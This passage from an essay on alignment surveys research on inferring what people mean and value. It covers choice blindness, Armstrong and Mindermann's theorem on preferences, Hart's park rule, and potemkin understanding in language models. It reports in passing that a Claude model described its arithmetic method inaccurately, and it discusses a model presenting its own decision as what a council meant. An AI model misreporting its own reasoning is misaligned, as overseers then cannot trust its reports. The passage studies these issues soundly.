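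The results for faces were less clear. People reported 60% of those swaps at once but could identify only 43% afterwards, though their pupils again widened even at swaps they never reported. Detection rates also vary widely with the design. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerised replication in Singapore, reported a rate of 16.9%. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, in which people rated what they saw on a scale, reported 40.5%. The original experiment probably overstated how often people miss such swaps.

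This may not be much help to someone who wants to learn people's preferences from their explanations. Eight of the ten silent participants in the photograph experiment said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they knew, or at least suspected, they hadn't chosen. A model that learned from those explanations would learn the wrong preferences whether or not the participants had noticed the swap.

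Other recent work suggests that people often know their reasons quite well. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. Some made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, and then reported how much each feature had mattered to them. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. The reported and estimated weights had an average correlation of 0.80 in one rental study and 0.86 in another, where 1 would be a perfect match. Decision scientists who read a description of these studies had predicted 0.44. For choices between real films, the average correlation was 0.57.

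Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy described that person's weights less accurately than the person did. This suggests that people have some direct knowledge of how they choose, although *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a 2025 paper on training introspection, notes that it is difficult to rule out the possibility that they infer it by observing themselves. Participants were worse at describing their overall method, such as whether they had looked at only one feature. Between 35% and 47% got the method entirely right, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

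These findings are compatible with the older ones, because Morris and colleagues gave people a list of sensible features and told them to pay attention to how they chose, while Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that people would find implausible. A person's account is probably a good guide to how they weigh things they know they care about, but not to influences that would strike them as silly.

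People can also be wrong about what influenced a decision without being wrong about its aim. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stockings experiment, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. The shoppers wanted the best pair, and the position of the stockings affected their judgement about which pair that was. An assistant faithful to their aim would tell them that the pairs were identical. One that learned only from their choices would always offer them the pair on the right, and one that learned only from their explanations would look for more of whatever they had praised.

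This answer assumes that favouring the pair on the right was a mistake, not a preference for things on the right. Everyone would agree, but it is hard to say what in the shoppers' behaviour shows this.

### Telling values from mistakes

Christiano isolated this difficulty by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to use this table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks the problem is wide open, even with better data than anyone could ever have.

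With the full table, an AI could imitate the person perfectly. To do better than the person, it would have to know which parts of their behaviour to leave out, and it can't learn that just by predicting the behaviour more accurately. So the AI needs a model of the person's mistakes. Christiano says such models are usually very simple. For example, a model might assume that people choose the best option most of the time and otherwise choose at random. This works for driving from one place to another, but he doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company. He also warns that the most principled answer to what the human brain is optimising may be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone is asking for.

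A person may plan every evening to exercise the next day, then watch television instead when the time comes. At least three accounts of this person fit everything they do.

| Account of the person | What they value more | How they choose | What an AI with their goals would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Television | They pick what they value most | Find them better programmes |
| Weak-willed | Exercise | They give in to what is easiest | Help them keep to the plan |
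| Perverse | Exercise | They pick what they value least | Get them to exercise, and discourage most of what they normally do |

The plans don't show which account is right, since a rational person might just enjoy making plans. The weak-willed and perverse accounts agree about exercise but about little else. If the person also eats when hungry and stops at red lights, the weak-willed account implies that they value food and safety, while the perverse account implies that they value hunger and collisions.

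Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is completely general. They describe a person with three mathematical objects. The policy π specifies what the person does in every situation. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1, according to how much the person values it. The planner p is whatever turns values into actions, including all the person's biases and lapses. A planner and a reward function fit the person if

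p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores R and always produces π meets this condition. A person's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any set of values.

An AI that acts on the wrong values could do a lot of harm by the person's own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret (its shortfall from the best possible score) under some reward function is at least half the largest regret any policy could have. No behavior by the person can rule out that reward function.

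Researchers already knew about milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every score in R doesn't change what a person prefers, and observers can resolve some other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. More observation can't resolve the ambiguity in the theorem, because the theorem holds even if the AI already knows everything the person would do.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

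Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two hypotheses that fit the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something, and they show that this preference favours the wrong accounts. Simplicity is therefore not a reason to dismiss the perverse account, even though it looks as contrived as quus, the odd rule in Kripke's puzzle about addition.

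Any pair that fits the person can be used to calculate π by applying the planner to the reward function. The pair must therefore contain all the information in π, and it can't be much simpler than π. But a few extra instructions are enough to turn π into any of these pairs:

- The person values nothing, and the planner just produces π.
- The person gives a score of 1 to whatever they do and 0 to everything else, and picks the action with the highest score.
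- The person gives a score of −1 to whatever they do and 0 to everything else, and picks the action with the lowest score.

If (p₀, R₀) is one of these absurd pairs and (p, R) is any other pair that fits, then

K(p₀, R₀) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is a small constant. The absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any explanation of the person could be. They include extreme versions of the rational and perverse accounts of the television watcher. The weak-willed account probably needs more information, such as what tempts the person, how strongly, and on which days they resist.

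We also can't use simplicity to distinguish a sensible account of a person's values from its exact opposite. Suppose we start with the person's true values and true planner. If we reverse the sign of every value, and use a planner that reverses the signs back before doing anything else, we get exactly the same behaviour. The new description is only slightly longer, but according to it, the person wants everything they really hate and constantly fails to get it.

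These results depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible account had a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which operations like reversing a sign take only a short program. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible account is more complex than the absurd ones. They support this with evidence that judgements about rationality depend on culture and circumstance. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in another, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If these judgements vary so much, they probably contain information that the behaviour alone does not.

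Even without the conjecture, simplicity doesn't favour the sensible account over its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value or what counts as acting reasonably. They point out that people judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share assumptions of this kind.

### How good the assumptions have to be

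Language models may be able to pick up these assumptions from text. People often write that they wish they had gone for a run, and others reply with advice about willpower. A model trained on millions of such exchanges will probably infer that the television watcher is weak-willed, which fits Barnett's observation that GPT-4 usually gave sensible answers about what people want. The theorem still applies to such a model, because writing is behaviour too, and treating people's regrets as evidence of their values is itself a normative assumption, though one that hardly anybody would reject. The theorem is a much more serious obstacle for a system that has to learn values from behaviour alone than for one that also learns how people talk about their mistakes.

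Even sensible assumptions about how people choose will be slightly wrong, which would be a serious problem if small errors in them led to large errors about what people value. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied when this happens in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their first result applies when actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. Whatever model of people the AI uses, and whatever actions it observes, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every situation but whose values are very far from those the AI infers. The proof gives this person a quirk at exactly the actions the AI happened to observe, a coincidence that Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

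Their second result gives a condition under which small errors stay small. Suppose that a list of numbers θ* describes the person's true values, and θ̃ the values that the AI infers. The person behaves according to π*, while the AI assumes they behave according to π̃. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[D(π*, π̃)],

where E stands for an average, D is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and the constant c is larger when behaviour distinguishes more sharply between similar values. If the AI's model of the person becomes twice as accurate by this measure, the limit on the average squared error in the inferred values also halves.

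The condition is that both the person's real behaviour and the assumed behaviour are "strongly log-concave" in the values. Roughly, if an option becomes less attractive as some value increases, it must not become more attractive again as the value increases further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because they have come to like chocolate even more. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition, but many natural biases that satisfy it. They ran experiments with small grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, and one experiment used data from real players. Small errors about how people act didn't cause large errors about their goals. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that experiments by Chan and colleagues also found that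 inferred goals improve as the model of people improves, though a wrong model could lead to large errors.

This result helps an AI that starts with roughly the right idea of the television watcher. If it slightly misjudges how weak their will is, it should only slightly misjudge how much they value exercise. But the perverse account is very different from the weak-willed one, and the result doesn't help to choose between them. Hong and colleagues also assume that only one set of values best fits the behaviour once the AI has the right model of the person, which leaves out the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

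That assumption can fail even for ordinary weaknesses. Psychologists have found that people often discount the future hyperbolically, which means a reward loses value quickly over the first few days of delay and more slowly after that. Suppose a reward D days away feels worth 1/(1 + D) of its full value. Television is worth 4 straight away, and exercise is worth 10 but takes two days to pay off. When the time comes, television feels worth 4 and exercise about 3.3, so the person watches television. A day earlier, television felt worth 2 and exercise 2.5, so the person sincerely planned to exercise. If each day of delay reduced the value by the same percentage, the preference would never reverse.

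Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that when people discount the future non-exponentially, their behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about their values to determine the best policy for them. An AI could therefore model their discounting correctly and still not know how best to help them.

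So to be faithful to such a person, an assistant has to take a view on which of their choices are mistakes. It can't simply adopt the person's own view, because that changes. The day before, they would say that watching television would be a lapse, but with the remote control in their hand, they might say that the plan was too ambitious. Most of us would side with the plan, but that assumes, reasonably, that people's decisions are more trustworthy when temptation is further away.

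We similarly assume that the engineer who approves a program with a subtle fault missed the fault, because engineers want their programs to work. An AI that assumed people want whatever they approve would conclude that the engineer likes faults of that kind.

### Cases nobody has decided

The shoppers and the television watcher at least had aims that somebody could identify correctly or incorrectly. In 1958 the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones. In the penumbra, the rule alone doesn't supply an answer, so a judge has to decide what it should be.

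Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that more careful drafting can't remove the problem, because rule-makers can't foresee everything that might happen, and so their aims are partly undecided too. The people who banned vehicles wanted a peaceful park and were willing to give up cars to get it. If they never thought about electric toy cars, they never decided whether the children's pleasure would be worth some noise. Someone who could read every thought they had on the day they made the rule would not find the answer. Hart's claim is much more modest than that of Kripke's sceptic, because Hart didn't doubt that the rule bans cars.

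The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that even the apparently clear cases depend on what a rule is for. He asked whether the ban would apply to a working army truck that local patriots wanted to put on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A rule's purposes settle many cases that its words leave open. For example, nobody thinks the rule was meant to keep out an ambulance on its way to an injured child. But purposes settle fewer cases when they conflict and nobody has ranked them, as with the toy car.

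Ronald Dworkin later argued that judges can nearly always find a right answer by working out which decision best fits and justifies the law as a whole. If he was right, a model has a right answer to match even in the penumbra. That answer would be little use for testing the model, though, because judges who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about it.

Wittgenstein's later philosophy offers a broader account of how people settle such questions. He held that the meaning of words lies in how people use them, and that people follow rules alike more because of similar training and a shared way of life than because of the rules themselves. In his lectures on mathematics, he discussed the order "leave the room and don't leave the room". He denied that logic prevents anyone from obeying it. People haven't learned a use for it, but they could learn one, such as staying in their seats while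 their minds wander. He also imagined a teacher who wants a pupil to apply the formula y = x² below the 100th step and doesn't mind what the pupil does after that. If the pupil asked what the teacher had meant them to do at step 100, the teacher would have no intention to report.

On this account, shared practice settles what words mean as people use them. If the park keeper lets a child bring in a toy car every weekend and nobody objects, the rule comes to allow toy cars. People who share a culture tend to apply words alike, and those who also share a social group do so even more.

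The account implies that developers should judge alignment by what a model does, not by whether it shares a person's mental picture. It also suggests training models on how people use instructions in real situations. More precise wording helps, but it doesn't prevent every misunderstanding. Even programmers, who write in exact formal languages, sometimes expect different results from the same command.

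Researchers who want evidence from inside the model can object that two models might follow a practice equally well so far and then respond differently to a new case. If the practice already determines the right response to the new case, developers have good reason to look inside the models to predict which will get it wrong. If it doesn't, looking inside may show what each model will do, but neither response yet departs from what people meant.

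Practices also differ between communities. In the Moral Machine experiment, a worldwide survey published in 2018, people chose which lives a self-driving car should save when it can't avoid a collision. They broadly agreed on saving humans over animals, but the preference for saving women was stronger in one group of countries than elsewhere. A carmaker that wanted its cars to do what people mean by driving responsibly would have to decide which people's views to follow.

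Success on checkable tasks is weak evidence about how a model handles undecided cases, because people who write tests with answer keys have good reason to leave out questions on which competent judges disagree. A model could get every question about cars and ambulances right without showing how it responds when there is no right answer.

A model can still respond well or badly when the intent is unsettled. Suppose a council official asks a model whether the old rule bans delivery robots, which nobody on the council had considered. A faithful model would explain which answers the rule's wording and purposes leave open, point out that the council never settled the question, and leave the decision to those with the authority to make it. If the model said that the rule also bans ambulances, it would have misunderstood the rule. If it said that the rule bans robots, it would be presenting its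 own decision as what the council meant.

The official might well believe it. In the Singapore experiment on choice blindness, people's preferences shifted towards the faces researchers had led them to think they had chosen, though the shift didn't last for days. A model that gives the same confident answer to everyone who asks about the park could have a more lasting effect. If people act on that answer for long enough, it will become the shared practice, and they will be right to say the rule means this.

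## Do models misunderstand in the same ways as people?

A council official who says the park rule bans cars but allows an ambulance has probably understood it, even if nobody asks about thousands of other vehicles. A few answers are enough because people usually misunderstand a rule in one of a few familiar ways, and well-chosen questions expose them. Exams rely on this too. Developers often test models on exams written for people, including medical exams and American college entrance tests, but a pass is weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person if models can go wrong in ways no examiner thought to check.

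### Keystone questions

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a mathematical condition. They start with everything someone might write that is relevant to a concept, such as definitions of a haiku and poems that may or may not be haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that marks each item as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. The set F_h contains every interpretation a person might have, including mistaken ones. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

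A keystone is a smallest set of items S for which the following holds:

if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who gets the whole keystone right must therefore have the correct interpretation. Suppose people misunderstood haiku in only two ways, by accepting any poem of three lines or by thinking the lines must also rhyme. The table shows how they would judge three poems that don't rhyme, and adds an odder interpretation that no person has.

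| Interpretation | 5-7-5, about a frog | 5-8-5, about a frog | 5-7-5, about a tractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | Yes |
| Any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5-7-5, and must rhyme | No | No | No |
| 5-7-5, but never about machines | Yes | No | No |

The two frog poems are a keystone for people, because only someone with the correct interpretation accepts the first and rejects the second. A model with the strange interpretation would also judge both correctly, but would then reject the tractor poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this kind of error a potemkin, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The rule about machines is as contrived as quus. Kripke's sceptic didn't need anyone to actually follow quus, but researchers can test whether models really have such interpretations.

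Keystones for people are also valid for models if F_l, the set of interpretations a model might have, is the same as F_h, the set a person might have. It would be enough for people to be capable of every misunderstanding a model could have. Good exam results can't show that this is true. The held-out guarantee covers only more questions from the same source, and whether a model that does well on them can use the concepts elsewhere depends on whether its possible misunderstandings are ones people could have.

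Strictly, a single strange misunderstanding in one model violates the condition. But exams could still be good evidence about models if such misunderstandings were rare, so it matters how often they occur.

### Defining a concept and using it

To measure this, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, since we normally assume that a person who can clearly define a haiku understands what one is. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, such as slant rhyme, strict dominance and the sunk cost fallacy. The models then had to decide whether examples fitted each concept, write new examples that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

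GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The potemkin rate is based on how often a model made mistakes with a concept it had defined correctly. Because guessing would get half of the yes-or-no classification questions wrong, the researchers doubled the error rate on those questions so that a rate of 1 means chance level.

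| Task | Average potemkin rate | Range across models | Average share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.66 | About 28% |
| Writing examples | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.62 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 | 40% |

These rates are high, but the argument works only if people who can define the concepts do much better. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks for comparison. They give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and the example of "out" and "soft" is convincing. It is less obvious that everyone who can define strict dominance could construct a game in which only one player has a strictly dominant strategy, since students often learn definitions they can't apply.

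Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a correct definition may not be enough to show understanding, since we might not think a student understood the quadratic formula until they had used it a few times. So they simulated longer keystones, which required a correct definition and several correct classifications. Models that passed these were only modestly more likely to succeed afterwards than models that had only given a correct definition. However, a model counted as successful only if it answered all ten further questions correctly. A model that was right 95% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would do so only about 60% of the time.

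To check whether models contradicted themselves, the researchers also asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether what it had written was an example. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means chance level, the average was 0.22, with GPT-4o at 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.03. A person who believes that haiku go 5-8-5 will still recognise their own poems as haiku, so the contradictions are better evidence of an unfamiliar kind of misunderstanding than the error rates are. They also make the mathematical framework harder to apply, because a model that contradicts itself doesn't have a single interpretation f.

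A final, automated test started from exam questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them and graded its own answers, and the researchers counted how often the grade differed from the expected one. The average rate, again doubled, was 0.62. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, undoes the doubling, which lowers the figure for Meta's Llama 3.3 from 0.82 to 0.41. Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on potemkins. It is more clearly a lower bound on mistakes of some kind, because one correct exam answer is hardly a keystone, and people also make slips when they grade their own work.

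All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat of the experiment on 2026 models. The rates show that the problem was common then, but they aren't estimates for current models.

The closest test of newer models is *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, by Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026). They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard for software engineering and made a faulty version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. For example, they removed "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter. They then asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whether each definition was correct.

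They had expected the models to recognise the official definitions almost perfectly and miss the subtle faults. Instead, most of the models spotted the faults but also rejected many of the official definitions, sometimes for made-up reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 was too lenient. It often pointed out a problem but accepted the definition anyway. Official definitions can be terse, so a careful engineer might reject some of them too. The test also didn't ask the models to use the terms, so it can't show whether the gap between defining terms and using them has closed.

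*BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense questions, suggests that progress has been large but uneven. On questions about what someone meant or wanted in a social situation, GPT-4o scored 33% and GPT-5.4, in its reasoning mode, scored 80%. On questions involving negation and exceptions, GPT-5.4 in the same mode had the lowest score of all the models, 47%, while the much older GPT-4o mini had the highest, 73%. The scores differ by multiples of about 7 points, which suggests that there were few questions of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

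### The right answer by a different rule

A model can interpret a task in an unfamiliar way and still reach the right answer, by a rule that people wouldn't use. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for such rules with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid.

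The researchers asked three models to give both the finished grid and the rule in words. They sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples without capturing it, and those that didn't fit the examples. People had seen the puzzles as pictures, while the models were given them either as pictures or as text with a number for each colour.

In one puzzle, the rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and one human participant described it that way. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong result on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 found the numbers that occurred least often and chose the second smallest, which happened to be right.

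The table gives the results for text puzzles, which the models could also use the programming language Python to solve.

| Solver | Correct grids | Share of correct grids with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 76% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | About 19% |
| People, from pictures | 73% | About 7% |

o3 got slightly more puzzles right than people did, but was much more likely to get them right without the intended idea. The size of this difference is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the share of people's correct grids with such rules would rise to about 26%, almost the same as for o3. That is unlikely, and the wording of the rules also suggests a real difference, since people wrote more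 about objects, shapes and lines, while the models wrote more about cells, rows and values.

Some of the difference probably comes from the format. A person looking at coloured squares can't sort them by colour number, but might be tempted to if they saw only a table of numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that others had taken high scores on the text version as proof that models reason with humanlike abstractions, and that the unintended rules are a problem for that claim whatever their cause.

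A model may also have produced its grid with a different rule from the one it stated. The stated rule and the grid agreed in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, so the rules are useful evidence of the models' methods, but they don't prove that the models followed them. A model didn't always solve a puzzle the same way, either. When the researchers ran a sample of puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class every time for only a little over half of them.

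When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the scores for correct grids instead understated what the models had grasped. o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29%. For Gemini, the figures were 24% and 6%. The models often had trouble seeing how large a grid was.

An unintended rule matters most when it gives a different answer from the intended rule on a new case. Renumbering the colours wouldn't affect a solver that removes the top and bottom objects, but it might change the answer of one that sorts by colour number. Preliminary experiments by the same team suggest that models depend on the standard numbering in two related sets of puzzles. Renumbering is an easy check, but the researchers knew to try it only because they had read the rules.

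### Small changes of wording, large changes of meaning

Researchers can also look for non-human misunderstandings by changing a question slightly, so that a person who understood it would change their answer. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) did this with 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies. They reworded each scenario so that it looked much the same but meant something different, sometimes by changing a single letter. They asked 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions.

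| Original | Reworded | People's average rating | GPT-4o mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94, then 0.48 | −3.90, then −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60, then −1.35 | 3.86, then 3.81 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | A tree from an injured kitten | 3.05, then 0.80 | 3.78, then 3.61 |
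| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Rats | −2.78, then 1.24 | −3.96, then −1.59 |

On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. In a person, that much agreement would be good evidence of understanding. But rewording the scenarios to give them new meanings changed people's average ratings by 2.20 points and the models' by only 0.42 to 1.25. The correlation between ratings of the original and reworded scenarios was 0.54 for people and 0.99 for GPT-4o mini, whose ratings hardly seemed to reflect the new meanings.

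The other models did better, with correlations of 0.80 for Llama 3.1 and 0.83 for Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, neither differed significantly from the figure for people. A second analysis, however, found that the new wording affected these two models' ratings differently from people's.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to text that looks similar, not to text with a similar meaning. The beard and prisoner examples fit this conclusion well. GPT-4o mini may have treated "shave" as a misprint for "shame", although the instructions stated that surprising words were not errors. The rat example is weaker evidence, because someone can understand that the traps are for rats and still disapprove. People also disagreed widely about many of the reworded scenarios, so a model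 can differ from the average human response without having misread anything. All four models are now old, and their results don't show how well newer ones would do.

The opposite test changes details that shouldn't matter. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), researchers rewrote ethical dilemmas by altering something trivial, such as the weather, where a reader who follows the meaning should give the same judgement as before. A model that ignored small changes altogether would do very well on this test and badly on Schröder and colleagues' scenarios, so neither test is enough without the other. (The same reasoning applies to tests that rephrase a request to see whether a model still follows its intent.)

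### Unwanted advice

In these experiments, a model could answer wrongly because it missed the relevant meaning, or because it picked up the meaning but didn't use it. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, tried to separate the two by looking inside small open models. In the main experiment, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. They say they are proud of it in some messages and ask for blunt criticism in others, but the messages all end in the same words.

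Kwon trained probes on the models' internal activity to tell which response the sender wanted. At the best layer, the probes were right every time in all six models, even for phrasings the probes hadn't been trained on. A classifier given only which words a message contained did no better than chance. When senders only implied what they wanted, for instance by mentioning that the birdhouse was a birthday present, the probes were right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word-only classifier.

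The models didn't always act on this information. Three of the six gave unrequested feedback on 35% to 43% of the messages from people who only wanted recognition, and the other three on 7% to 18%. When Kwon told one model to consider what the person was looking for, the share of suitable replies fell from 65% to 45%, although a more explicit instruction raised it to 93%.

To test whether the information could guide the replies, Kwon added a learned pattern to the models' internal activity while they wrote. In the three models that had often given unwanted feedback, this raised the share of suitable replies to between 85% and 98%. Adding random patterns of the same size to two of these models had much less effect. But in the two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, the learned pattern also suppressed criticism that people had asked for. When people asked for feedback, the share of replies that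 gave it fell from 77% to 7% in one model and from 80% to 12% in the other. If the pattern had made these models better at following the sender's wishes, they would have kept giving criticism to people who wanted it.

The steering test failed on a second kind of intent, in which people described a difficulty and wanted either support or practical help. The probes still classified which they wanted correctly 71% to 86% of the time, but in the two models Kwon steered, random patterns changed the replies as much as the learned one did. This is evidence that the models represented the intent, but there is no good evidence that the representation could control what they wrote.

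People also give unwanted advice, often to friends they can see are just proud of something, so this failure isn't unique to models. The study is more useful as a warning against inferring one ability from another. A model that can work out what the sender wants may not act on it, and an exam question about the sender's wishes tests only whether the model can work them out.

### Uneven understanding

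Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that Mancoridis and colleagues are wrong to call such understanding an illusion. GPT-4o correctly explained the rhyme scheme and said that "out" doesn't rhyme with "soft", so they think its understanding was uneven rather than absent.

Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury with new members every day. Each day's jurors read the notes that earlier jurors left and add their own. Some jurors are experts, while others just count how often a name comes up in the evidence, and nobody is in charge. At the end, the jury still has to give a single verdict. Similarly, each layer of a language model contains many mechanisms that work in parallel, using what earlier layers have produced and adding to it. They call this arrangement polyphonic, echoing the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin's account of the many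 independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels.

A model can therefore contain a sound mechanism and still give a wrong answer. The question may fail to activate the mechanism, or activate it with the wrong information. Cruder mechanisms may outweigh it, or the model may have to answer before it has worked through the problem. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment in which models failed to match opening and closing brackets. When researchers strengthened the more reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%.

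Queloz and Beckmann also discuss a small model that learned to predict taxi routes in Manhattan. Researchers found that it made strange mistakes when they forced it to take detours, and concluded that it had not learned the street map. In later work with a colleague, Queloz and Beckmann found an accurate map inside the model. On longer or diverted trips, the model had lost track of its position on the map.

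Good answers can be just as misleading. One model classified film reviews reliably but depended partly on actors' names, and it often changed its verdict when researchers swapped one name for another. Even when a model's method is sound, the model may describe it incorrectly. One of Anthropic's Claude models added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the standard school method.

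Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the model's sound mechanisms are, and hold is how reliably they control what it does. Patchy results could come from shallow understanding with a firm hold or deep understanding with a weak one. A model that lacks a sound mechanism needs to learn one, while a model that has one may only need better coordination or more time to reason.

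This is a good objection to the word "illusion", but it supports Mancoridis and colleagues' main point about exams. If different mechanisms produce a model's definitions and its poems, a correct definition is poor evidence that the poem will be right. The defence is also limited, because Queloz and Beckmann say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case only if a sound mechanism controls the output. By that standard, GPT-4o probably didn't understand what it was doing when it ended the line with "soft", even if it had some understanding of rhyme. Someone who depends on a code checker needs its understanding to control its verdicts, because a model that can recognise a fault but still approves the program is no more useful to them than one that can't recognise the fault.

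So a test result mainly supports conclusions about the ability it tested, under similar conditions. A model that explains a concept well still needs separate tests of whether it can apply the concept, find mistakes in other people's use of it, and predict what follows from it. If it fails one of these tests, developers learn not to rely on it for that kind of work, but they still don't know why it failed. Testing it again with more time to reason is one simple way to find out more.

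Written reasoning may help models coordinate their abilities, much as people often use pen and paper to turn half-remembered ideas into an explanation. The evidence from Mancoridis and colleagues is mixed. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, contradicted itself much less than GPT-4o did. But its more consistent answers were not necessarily more correct, since it was no better at writing examples of the concepts it had defined and was worse at editing them.

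### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could settle whether human exams are valid for models by giving the same new tasks to people and to current models. Both groups would first answer a keystone that included a few applications as well as a definition. The people and models that passed would then get a wide range of further tasks, in the same format and with the same time to reason. If the models failed about as often as the people, and mostly in ways that teachers would recognise, exam results would support much the same conclusions about both. If the models did much worse, or made mistakes that people who passed almost never make, the exam would not be valid for those models.

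Only experiments inside the models could show whether the remaining failures came from missing understanding or from understanding that had too little effect on the answers. Researchers would need to find a mechanism in cases where a model used a concept correctly, strengthen it in cases where the model failed, and check that the mistakes disappeared. The same change would also have to work on kinds of task they hadn't used to find the mechanism, correct far more mistakes than random changes of the same size, and leave correct answers unchanged. Success would show that the model had understood more than its answers suggested. If the experiment failed, the result would be less conclusive, because the researchers might have missed the mechanism.

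## Does success on checkable work carry over to work people cannot check?

Exams written for people may be poor tests for models, but developers have other ways to study how far good results carry over to different tasks. They can train a model on one kind of work and see how its behaviour changes on another. They can also compare its scores on easily checked tests with experts' judgments of work that is slower and harder to check. Neither method can test work that nobody can judge, so any conclusion about that work is an extrapolation.

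### What a narrow set of examples teaches

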